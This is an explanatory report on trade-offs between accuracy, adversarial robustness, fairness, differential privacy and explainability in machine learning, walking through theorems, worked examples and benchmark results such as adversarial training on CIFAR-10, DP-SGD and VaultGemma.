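# Trade-offs between accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy and explainability in AI

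## What are the requirements of trustworthy AI, and what does it mean for them to conflict?

Trustworthy AI usually means AI systems that people can reasonably rely on, and the research on building them. For a long time developers judged a model mainly by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the right answer. But an accurate model can still misread an image after tiny changes to it, make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others, or leak personal data from its training set. Researchers have responded by drawing up lists of further requirements.

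Lists of the requirements of trustworthy AI vary somewhat, but robustness, fairness, privacy and explainability are on all three discussed here. *Trustworthy AI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists six requirements, including environmental well-being. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) also lists six, with human agency and oversight in place of environmental well-being. The third list is from another paper titled *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a survey for people who build AI products. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) takes its notion of trustworthiness from that survey.

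Before anyone can say that two requirements conflict, they need a way to measure both.

### Accuracy and robustness

A classifier is a model that assigns a label to each input, such as "stop sign" to a photograph. Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it labels correctly. Robustness in the broad sense covers unexpected conditions, such as a car's camera working in rain or at night. A narrower sense, which is easier to measure, assumes an attacker who may alter each input within a fixed limit, such as changing every pixel by no more than a set amount. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly under such an attack. It can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave any input unaltered.

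Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a contest between developer and attacker:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over a ∈ A of L(θ, x + a, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, and θ the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss, which is high when the prediction is bad, and A is the set of alterations the attacker can make. The attacker picks the alteration that maximizes the loss, and the developer picks the weights that minimize this worst-case loss.

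Adversarial training follows the formula directly. At each training step, a program searches for the alteration to the input that most increases the current model's loss. It takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. The developer then updates the model's weights using the altered input and its correct label.

As Mądry and colleagues say, nobody can be certain that a given attack finds the worst alteration, so the accuracy measured by attacking a model is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. Their best model for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack.

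### Fairness

Group fairness means equality between groups of people in some measured result, and the choice of result matters a great deal. One measure is the accuracy gap, the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups. Another is equal selection rates, often called demographic parity, which means the system picks the same share of each group. A third is equal true positive rates, or equal opportunity, which means the system picks the same share of the people in each group who merit a positive decision.

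Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with hiring, which made-up numbers can make clearer. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that involves heavy lifting, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women can do it. A model that hires exactly those people has no accuracy gap, and its true positive rate is 100% in both groups, but it selects 60% of the men and 30% of the women. To select 45% of each, it could turn away 15 able men and hire 15 women who cannot do the job. Accuracy then falls to 85% for both groups, so there is still no accuracy gap. But the true positive rate is now 75% for men and 100% for women, so this model, like the first, is fair by some measures and unfair by another.

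### Privacy

A common test of privacy is the membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Revealing this can be harmful in itself, for instance if all the records came from patients of one clinic. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, points out that a failed attack is weak evidence of privacy, since a stronger one might succeed. Researchers therefore want a guarantee that holds against any attack.

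Differential privacy (DP) is such a guarantee. Adding or removing one training record must barely change what the training procedure is likely to produce. In the definition that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, a randomised procedure M has (ε, δ)-DP if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

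Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller value means more privacy. Ignoring δ, one person's record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the limit is nearly 3,000 times as likely, which on paper is hardly a guarantee. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the guarantee fails, and it should preferably be less than one divided by the number of records.

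The standard way to train a neural network with DP is DP-SGD. Ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a random group of examples and computes a gradient for each, which is the direction and strength with which that example would push the weights. It then moves the weights according to the average. DP-SGD adds two operations. It clips each example's gradient, so that any gradient longer than a limit C shrinks to length C, and it adds random noise in proportion to C:

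step = (sum of the clipped gradients + noise of scale σC) ÷ number of examples in the group

Clipping each example's gradient limits how much any single record can influence the model, and the noise hides the remaining influence. The clipping has to happen before the gradients are averaged, so the method must compute a separate gradient for each example. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, computing these per-example gradients is the slowest part of the method.

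Every training step uses up some of the privacy budget, and the final ε depends partly on the accounting method. Abadi and colleagues give the example of 10,000 steps, each on about 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. For the same model, their method gives an ε of about 1.26, while the best earlier method gives about 9.34, because their proof is better.

### Explainability

Explainability has no comparable formula. Li and colleagues distinguish models that are explainable by design from models that have to be explained afterwards. A short decision tree or a linear model is explainable by design, because a person can read off how it reaches its answer. Deep neural networks have to be explained afterwards, usually with a second, simpler model. LIME, a widely used method, fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and reports which features had the most weight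 there.

Researchers can measure the fidelity of such an explanation, meaning how closely the simple model matches the network. For models that are explainable by design, they sometimes count the rules or measure the depth of a decision tree. Others ask users how satisfied they are, or test whether people do a task better with the explanation. Li and colleagues regard measuring explainability directly as an unsolved problem, so any estimate of the trade-off between explainability and other requirements depends heavily on which substitute measure the researchers chose.

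### The frictions that Li and colleagues list

Li and colleagues describe conflicts between these requirements in a short passage on open problems. They begin with transparency, which they define as disclosing information about a system throughout its life. Disclosing too much about datasets and algorithms can leak private data and trade secrets, and details of the mechanism can help hackers. A badly chosen explanation may also lead users to follow wrong decisions. They advise setting the level of disclosure separately for the public, operators and auditors.

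The other cases concern the algorithms. Making a model adversarially robust or explainable tends to lower its accuracy. During training, improving robustness can reduce fairness, and vice versa. Some explanation methods have also turned out to be unfair. The survey concludes that developers cannot reach trustworthiness by "hillclimbing on a set of disjoint criteria", that is, by improving one score after another as if the scores were independent.

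The same survey describes many cases in which requirements help each other. For example, recording where data came from makes a system more transparent and also helps defend against attackers who tamper with the training set. Some researchers have used differential privacy to make models more robust. Liu and colleagues similarly report that robust models tend to be easier to interpret, but that defences against adversarial attacks can make membership inference easier. A single technique can therefore help with one requirement and hurt another, so labelling a whole pair of requirements as compatible or conflicting would be too simple.

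The passage on frictions relies on citations and measures none of these conflicts. The 2021 version of the survey included a small experiment in an appendix, on face verification (what a phone does when it checks its owner's face before unlocking). At a setting where it wrongly accepted one non-matching pair in 100,000, the baseline model recognised 79.8% of true matches. A form of adversarial training lowered this to 72.1%, and a method for explainability lowered it to 75.7%. A model that combined both with methods for fairness and for adapting to new groups of users scored 79.1%, almost the same as the baseline. I would be wary of reading much into that, since the models with the explainability method started from different pretrained weights. The conflict between robustness and fairness was too small to be significant, which the researchers attributed to their datasets.

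### Harm in every pair

Cresswell more systematically reviewed the conflicts among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification, which means having a model indicate how sure it is. These five requirements form ten pairs, or twenty cases if each requirement's effect on the other is counted separately. Cresswell found a documented harm in all twenty cases.

Some of these harms have been measured. One team tested six defences against adversarial attacks and found that all six made membership inference more successful. Other harms follow from how the techniques work. LIME's small linear model differs depending on whether the input was in the training data, which an attacker can exploit. Checking a model for fairness usually means collecting data on race, age or gender, which privacy rules protect.

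Cresswell infers from this that harmful interactions are "commonplace and pervasive". If they are pervasive, the argument goes, they should appear in every combination, even when only one main technique per requirement is considered, and they do. This inference is weaker than it looks, because Cresswell says that the review is selective and looks only for harm. With a large enough literature, such a search will find harm in every combination even if harm is unusual. Suppose there were fifty independent studies of each of the twenty combinations, and only one study in ten found harm. The chance of finding at least one harmful result in all twenty would still be about 90%.

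The entries also differ in kind. In one, an attacker alters an input so that the explanation changes but the prediction stays the same. This is a defect of the explanation and does not make the model itself less robust. I think the evidence supports calling conflicts widespread, in the sense that they can arise between any two requirements. The review cannot establish how large they are or how often a developer will meet one.

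### Three kinds of conflict

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation for why conflicts are so widespread. Each requirement means that a model must stay stable under some change. Privacy requires stability when one person's record is removed, fairness when a protected attribute such as age is different, and robustness when the environment is different. An explainable model should ignore irrelevant changes and respond predictably to relevant ones. But a model can become more accurate on the existing data by using any pattern that helps prediction, including patterns it must ignore to meet the other requirements.

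On this view the trade-offs are inherent, but some of the loss they cause may still be avoidable. Binkyte and colleagues simulated a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital. Age influenced the prediction through laboratory results, which they counted as legitimate, and through type of insurance, which they did not. A standard fairness penalty suppressed both influences and considerably reduced accuracy. A method that used the causal relationships between the variables could drop the insurance data and keep the laboratory results. This is a single synthetic example built to make the point, but it shows how a blunt technique can increase the loss that comes with meeting a requirement.

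Sorting conflicts by what could remove them is therefore useful. Some cannot be removed, because it is provable that no method can satisfy both requirements at once. Some arise from a particular technique, and a better technique might avoid them. Others shrink as developers add data or computing power.

The hiring example contains a provable conflict. Suppose the system must select the same share t of able applicants in both groups, and the same share f of those who cannot do the job. It then selects 0.6t + 0.4f of the men and 0.3t + 0.7f of the women. These shares are equal only if t = f, which means that the system ignores ability.

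Privacy and fairness can conflict in the same way. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) recounts a 2019 proof by Cummings and colleagues that no classifier can combine DP at δ = 0, exactly equal true positive rates and better accuracy than a constant answer such as "hire everyone". The inequality above implies that, when δ = 0, an output that is impossible on one dataset must be impossible on every dataset that differs from it by one record. But a classifier that is exactly fair on one dataset may no longer be exactly fair when a single record changes. A procedure that requires exact fairness then cannot produce that classifier on the changed dataset, so it cannot produce it on the original either.

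Theorems like this hold only under their exact conditions, and the same paper notes that its result does not cover algorithms with δ above zero. *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) shows that perfect fairness and DP can be compatible when the task is to select people from a pool. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that, even without a privacy requirement, exactly equal true positive rates rule out useful accuracy for some distributions of data. But Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that slightly relaxing fairness measures that are incompatible in theory leaves a large set of models that satisfy them together.

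Some trade-offs come from a particular technique. DP-SGD, for example, clips gradients, which shortens long ones the most, and these often come from groups that are hard to classify. The definition of DP doesn't require clipping. Other trade-offs ease with more resources. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary inputs, so a trade-off in a small network may ease in a larger one. In DP-SGD, averaging over a larger group of examples dilutes the noise.

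Researchers cannot tell from one experiment which kind of conflict caused a drop in accuracy. They have to change the method or the amount of data and see whether the drop remains. Even if it does, that does not prove the drop is unavoidable. Such experiments trace the Pareto frontier. A model is on this frontier if every other available model that does better on one requirement does worse on another. A new technique or a larger dataset can move the frontier by making better models available, but it cannot move it past a proven limit.

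## Must a robust, fair or explainable model be less accurate?

On standard image tests, robust models are clearly less accurate than ordinary ones, though nobody has proved that they have to be. A fair model may lose a lot of accuracy or almost none, depending on the measure of fairness. Explainable models do well on data in tables, but explainable language models are still far less capable than ordinary ones of similar cost.

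### A provable conflict between accuracy and robustness

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a simple problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability p and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each weak feature is drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve's average is a small number η if the label is +1 and −η if it is −1.

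Weak features predict the label well only in combination. With 100 of them and η = 0.3, each has the right sign about 62% of the time, while their average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. An accurate classifier therefore has to use them. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, here 0.6, can give the weak features the distribution they would have under the opposite label. The same shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature.

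The theorem is that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δp ÷ (1 − p)

If p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the classifier is at least 99% accurate on ordinary inputs. In 5% of these inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones, taken together, point to the right label. The classifier makes mistakes on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these cases. Under attack, the strong feature is right in 95% of inputs and the weak ones point to the wrong label. The classifier can't tell this disagreement from the ordinary kind, so it again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, and is now wrong. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all inputs. In the remaining 5%, the strong and weak features both point to the wrong label, and a classifier that already makes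 its 1% of mistakes elsewhere gets these wrong too.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. Robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by about five points here, and more data or better training cannot prevent that loss. The loss grows as the strong feature gets less reliable, and would disappear if the feature were always right. Dohmatob (2019), in *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, uses a version in which the strong feature is right 70% of the time. By the same formula, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy there has robust accuracy of at most 2.3%, while one that uses only the strong feature is 70% accurate.

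### Do real images have this problem?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image datasets are different. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, even the closest training images from different classes differ by about 0.21 in at least one colour value. The usual attack can change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03.

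If images from different classes always differ by more than twice the largest change an attacker can make, an altered image is still closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that picks the nearest class would then be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues proved that such a classifier exists for separated data, so they see no inherent trade-off on these benchmarks.

The two theorems don't contradict each other, because the classes in the first construction have overlapping bell curves and so are not separated. The second proof is of limited practical help. Finding the nearest class exactly would require knowing every image that could belong to each class, and closer pairs of images from different classes may exist outside the dataset. Yang and colleagues found that existing robust training methods lower accuracy. They attributed this to the methods, which either let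 the network's output change too sharply around an image or produce a network that does not generalize well enough to new images.

The second problem comes partly from a shortage of data. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) discuss a simplified model with two bell-shaped classes and d features, in which one labelled example is enough for high clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is lower, but they prove that on the order of √d further examples, which may be unlabelled, can close the gap.

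### What robustness costs in practice

Papers on adversarial training usually report a robust model's clean accuracy but not an ordinary model's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the two for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack. Where possible, it matched each model with an ordinary one of the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers). CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

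| Test and attack limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, limit of 0.5 on the overall change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
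| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

The mean loss ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points. Some robust models did better than their ordinary counterparts, but never by more than 0.4 points.

These figures are rough. Of the 184 matches, 94 use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The ordinary scores come from papers and code collections that used different training recipes, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of adversarial training.

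The 17.5-point gap for CIFAR-100 is probably too large. Bunzel lists the most robust model on that test, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, as 20.21 points below its ordinary match. That implies the match scored 95.34%, exactly the score listed for its architecture on the much easier CIFAR-10. A similar ordinary network scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the comparison seems to use a CIFAR-10 score by mistake. The 14.0-point gap from exact matches is more reliable, though it is based on only ten models.

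The averages also mix older models with newer ones, the latest from 2024. On CIFAR-10, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 87.1% for those published in 2018 to 91.4% for those from 2024. The most robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit. Mądry and colleagues' best model in 2017 had 46% robust accuracy under a weaker set of attacks.

A cleaner way to measure the cost is to train one architecture repeatedly against stronger and stronger attacks. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, did this on CIFAR-10 with a network called WideResNet-28-10:

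| Attack limit in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 94.7% | 14.1% |
| 2/255 | 93.2% | 28.3% |
| 4/255 | 90.9% | 39.8% |
| 8/255 | 86.4% | 45.1% |

The first 14-point gain in robust accuracy lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. Raising the perturbation limit from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 4.5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 5.3. A developer who accepts partial robustness can therefore avoid most of the loss in clean accuracy.

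Hou and Liu also trained a network that takes the expected strength of the attack as an extra input. It scores 94.6% on clean images and 46.6% under the strongest attack. These figures understate the trade-off because they come from different settings of the input, and real attacks come without warning. On a smaller network, the setting for clean images gave 93.9% clean accuracy but only 11.7% robust accuracy, while the setting for strong attacks gave 87.4% and 45.2%. The second setting still beats ordinary adversarial training of the same network, which gave 84.1% and 43.1%, so the method reduces the trade-off but does not remove it.

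Other methods from 2026 have made smaller gains. Wang, Ye and colleagues found that weakening the attack on training images near the boundary between two classes barely changed robustness but could raise clean accuracy, so some of the usual loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. Their full method reached 87.54% clean accuracy and 51.76% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, against 87.49% and 50.96% for standard adversarial training of the same network. The most robust model in *VanillaBench* scores much higher on both measures with a far larger network. This suggests that network size and data have mattered more than refinements of the training objective, although the comparison was not a controlled experiment.

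Adversarial training still lowers accuracy when it starts from a strong pretrained model. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026), it reduced an image model's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 96.3% to 85.0%. Updating only 3.6% of the weights gave slightly more robustness, but accuracy on unaltered images was lower still, at 82.6%.

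The loss of accuracy can be much smaller on data other than images. Hou and Liu tested a model that sorts news articles by topic against an attacker that replaced words with similar ones. The strongest adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered articles only from 94.2% to 93.1%. It raised accuracy under the most permissive attack from 7.9% to 23.3%, so the model still misclassified most attacked articles.

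### Why the cost of fairness depends on the measure

In the earlier hiring example, a perfect model could have equal true positive rates without losing accuracy, but it had to make mistakes to select both groups at equal rates. The minimum number of mistakes depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose a system assesses two groups of 100 people, with 60 qualified people in the first and 40 in the second.

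If the system selects s people from each group, with s between 40 and 60, it must turn away at least 60 − s qualified people in the first group and accept at least s − 40 unqualified people in the second. That adds up to at least 20 mistakes among 200 people, or 10%, and any s outside this range causes more. For any two groups of equal size, the minimum error rate is half the difference between their shares of qualified people.

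No training method can avoid this, but a developer can relax the requirement. If the selection rates are allowed to differ by up to 10 percentage points, the minimum error falls to 5%. The calculation assumes that the labels are correct. If past discrimination made some qualified people in the second group look unqualified in the records, some decisions counted as errors would be correct. Accuracy measured on those records would then overstate how much fairness reduces accuracy.

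Real predictors are imperfect, so even equalising true positive rates may reduce accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested this in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. In each case a programme could help only a limited number of people, and a model ranked candidates by predicted need. The researchers set a separate cut-off for each group so that the programme reached the same share of those in need in every group. They measured accuracy as the share of selected people who needed help, and found that the loss was negligible.

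A likely reason is that different cut-offs only affect people near the margin. Choosing someone with a 48% chance of needing help over someone with a 50% chance barely reduces accuracy. The finding does not contradict the 10% minimum, because it concerns a measure of fairness that a perfect predictor would satisfy. It also covers only a handful of programmes, and the loss of accuracy could be larger where a model predicts much worse for one group than for another.

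*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer companion study of small decision trees that also found little conflict. Among trees almost as accurate as the best one, the study found individual trees that did as well on fairness, robustness or stability as models trained specifically for that property. It checked each property separately, so it does not show that one tree can do well on all of them.

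### Explainable models for data in tables

The Rashomon set is the set of models that are almost as good as the best one, which in practice often means within one to three points of accuracy. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set matters for a debate described in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025). One side holds that more accurate models are generally harder to explain, and the other that this trade-off is uncommon in practice.

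The best-known argument for the second view comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. For many datasets, many different models have nearly the same accuracy. If this group of models, called the Rashomon set, is large, it probably contains at least one simple enough for people to understand. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did.

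This argument makes it likely, but not certain, that a large set contains a simple model. Rudin applies the argument mainly to data whose features mean something by themselves, such as a person's age or income. The individual pixels of a photograph mean little by themselves, so a short list of rules about them is unlikely to work.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test on 216 real tabular datasets. Of its sixteen interpretable methods, nine predict numbers and seven choose between two classes, with four methods counted in both groups. On the 79 classification datasets, the explainable boosting machine was slightly ahead, one other method was clearly behind, and the rest performed similarly. The explainable boosting machine learns a curve for each feature and adds up the results, so a person can see what each feature contributed.

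The choice of model mattered more in the 137 datasets that required predicting a number. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best, while plain linear models were among the weakest. The simplest models can therefore lose accuracy when relationships are nonlinear, though other interpretable models can capture those relationships.

The main drawback of a simpler model is sometimes longer computing time rather than lower accuracy. One method searches for the best small decision tree instead of building a tree one split at a time. Its trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and almost as accurate, but training took about a hundred times as long.

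The benchmark includes no black-box models, so it cannot show what a developer gives up by avoiding them. Billa and colleagues cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues that can. It compared seven additive models, a family that includes the explainable boosting machine, with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty datasets, and found no strict trade-off. These results support Rudin's view for tabular data, if a set of curves counts as an explanation. They provide little evidence about images or text.

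### What a simple model gives up instead

An accurate and simple model may still be easy to attack. Hsu and colleagues studied lists of if-then rules and small decision trees. If the first rule on a list is "if there are no previous offences, predict no rearrest", an attacker can get that prediction for anyone by changing one entry in that person's record. Small trees do have a privacy advantage, since a tree with fewer leaves can carry less information about its training data.

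An organisation that has a Rashomon set of trees and detects an attack on one could switch to another without retraining. Hsu and colleagues altered inputs to fool the best tree in the set, then tested the other trees on those inputs. Trees whose ordinary predictions differed most from the best tree's tended to resist the attack better. However, the reported robustness is that of the tree that resisted the attack best, and in practice the organisation would have to work out which tree that is.

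Releasing many different trees also reveals more about the training data. The researchers trained trees on 100 records and gave up to 200 trees to a program that tries to reconstruct those records. The program became more accurate as it received more trees, especially when the trees differed a lot. This is a severe test because there were so few records. The researchers argue that for large datasets, releasing the whole set of trees should reveal little about whether any one person's record was included. An organisation can also avoid most of this leakage by keeping the spare trees private.

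### Explainable language models

Because nobody can replace a language model with a short list of rules, researchers at OpenAI have tried to make the network itself easier to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

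To measure interpretability, the researchers chose simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without making it fail. The remaining part is called a circuit, and smaller circuits are easier to understand. The circuits in sparse models were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In the quotation-mark task, the researchers could follow every step. The network detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies that information to the place where the quotation must close.

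Setting more weights to zero in a network of a given size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger networks made better predictions with circuits of the same size, which is evidence that the trade-off between capability and interpretability is not fixed. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than leading language models have. Sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability.

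## What does protecting privacy cost in accuracy and fairness?

Training with differential privacy (DP) usually makes a model less accurate. For language models, the loss equals several years of progress, though more data and computing power reduce it. DP also often widens the gaps between groups of people, but this depends on the dataset and the measure of fairness.

### A language model trained with DP from the start

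Many developers use DP only when they adapt a finished language model to private data, which doesn't protect personal details the model memorized earlier. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) describes a Google model with one billion weights trained with DP throughout, with a privacy budget ε of at most 2.

To test for memorization, the researchers took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Google's ordinary Gemma models sometimes did, but VaultGemma never did, even when the researchers counted near-copies.

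Its scores on standard tests were much lower than those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |

Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma about as useful as models trained without differential privacy (DP) about five years earlier, such as GPT-2. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates how much DP reduces usefulness, because VaultGemma also used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2 and trained on short passages to save computing power.

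The guarantee also protects only one passage of 1,024 tokens at a time. At ε = 2, including a passage can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, ignoring the small allowance δ. But some documents entered the training data up to seven times. If a passage appears seven times, the ε values add up to 14 and the limit rises to about 1.2 million times. A person whose details appear on many web pages therefore gets much less protection than ε = 2 suggests.

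### How data and computing power reduce the loss

DP-SGD divides the noise it adds by the number of examples in the batch. Suppose the clipping limit C and the noise setting σ are both 1, and the model has a billion weights. Before this division, the noise across all the weights has a length of about 32,000, the square root of a billion. Dividing by a batch of 1,000 examples leaves noise of length 32, far more than the average gradient, whose length is at most 1. With a batch of 500,000, the noise has a length of 0.06. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 passages.

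Larger batches take more computing power. More data also helps. With the batch size fixed, each record is used less often, so less noise is needed for the same ε.

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how computing power, the amount of data and the privacy parameter ε combine. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 levels of noise, and fitted a function that predicts the loss. Increasing computing power, data or ε alone eventually stopped helping, but increasing them together kept reducing the noise. With 100 million records and ε = 1, for example, computing power beyond about 10²⁰ operations brought little improvement.

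The best model size is also much smaller with DP. For 10²² training operations, McKenna and colleagues recommend about 100 million weights, against about 10 billion without DP. One likely reason is that the total noise grows with the number of weights. Computing power is better used on bigger batches than on more weights. VaultGemma processed about 53,000 tokens per weight during training, compared with the usual recommendation of 20 for ordinary models.

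The experiments used batches of 1,024, and McKenna and colleagues calculated the effects of larger batches rather than testing them. A refined version of their method predicted VaultGemma's loss to within 1%, so relying on calculation does not seem to have been a serious weakness.

Pretraining on public data and using DP only for the private data loses less accuracy, but works best when the public and private data are similar. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, pretrained an image model on upright photographs and then fine-tuned it with DP on photographs rotated by different amounts. Accuracy was 91% with no rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees.

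### More factual errors

VaultGemma's low TriviaQA score suggests that DP makes it especially hard to learn facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on AI topics and 231 on science topics, all absent from GPT-J's original training data. The model then wrote an article for each title, and a second language model split the text into individual claims and checked them against the real article.

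| Version of GPT-J | Supported claims, AI topics | Supported claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On AI topics, the drop from 37.7% to 31.6% was significant both across all responses and in a comparison by topic. The smaller drop at ε = 16 was significant across responses (p = 0.009) but not by topic (p = 0.079). The comparison by topic is stricter because articles on the same topic are not independent evidence. On science topics, both drops were significant on both tests.

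The first row of the table matters for interpreting these drops. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims about AI by 4.8 points, and DP removed most or all of that gain. On articles that GPT-J had probably seen in its original training, DP made almost no difference. DP fine-tuning therefore seems to stop a model from learning new facts but not to damage what it learned earlier.

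However, the model can give false information about things it failed to learn. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system, both DP versions described a video game. Five graduate students also checked claims from 30 of the AI articles. Among the articles that had scored well in the automatic check, they found support for 54% of claims without DP and 32% at ε = 16.

Part of this loss follows from the definition of DP. Suppose a fact appears in only one record, and a model trained without that record would state it with a probability of one in a million. At ε = 2, adding the record can raise this to at most about seven in a million, again ignoring δ, so no training method can teach the model the fact while keeping that guarantee. At ε = 16, the same calculation gives a limit above 100%, so the definition doesn't prevent the model from learning the fact. The errors at ε = 16 must come from DP-SGD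 and the training settings chosen for it, and a better method might avoid some of them.

### Why DP can harm some groups more

Clipping affects groups unequally when their gradients differ in size. Suppose the clipping limit is 1 and a batch has 100 examples. Ninety come from a majority group and have gradients of size 0.8. The other ten come from a minority group that the model fits badly, so their gradients have size 4.

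| | Majority total | Minority total | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | 90 × 0.8 = 72 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 36% |
| After clipping | 90 × 0.8 = 72 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 12% |

Clipping leaves the majority's gradients alone and cuts the minority's influence on the model by three-quarters.

Raising the limit to 4 would restore the 36% share, but the noise grows in proportion to the limit, so noise of size 1 at the lower limit would become size 4. The minority's total stays at ten times the noise, while the majority's falls from 72 times the noise to 18. In this example, the higher limit makes treatment more equal only by hurting the majority.

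Xu and Chen used a mathematical analysis to identify three causes of unequal harm: clipping, some groups supplying less data, and some groups having weaker features, meaning that the patterns which identify the right answer are fainter. They proved an upper limit on the loss for each group, and the part of that limit due to privacy noise doubles if the group's share of the data halves. In their experiment with handwritten digits, most of the digits that a DP model misread were badly written, which fits this account. The noise also raises their limit on the loss under adversarial attack, so DP may reduce robustness too. The proofs cover only networks with two layers, and actual losses may be lower than the upper limits.

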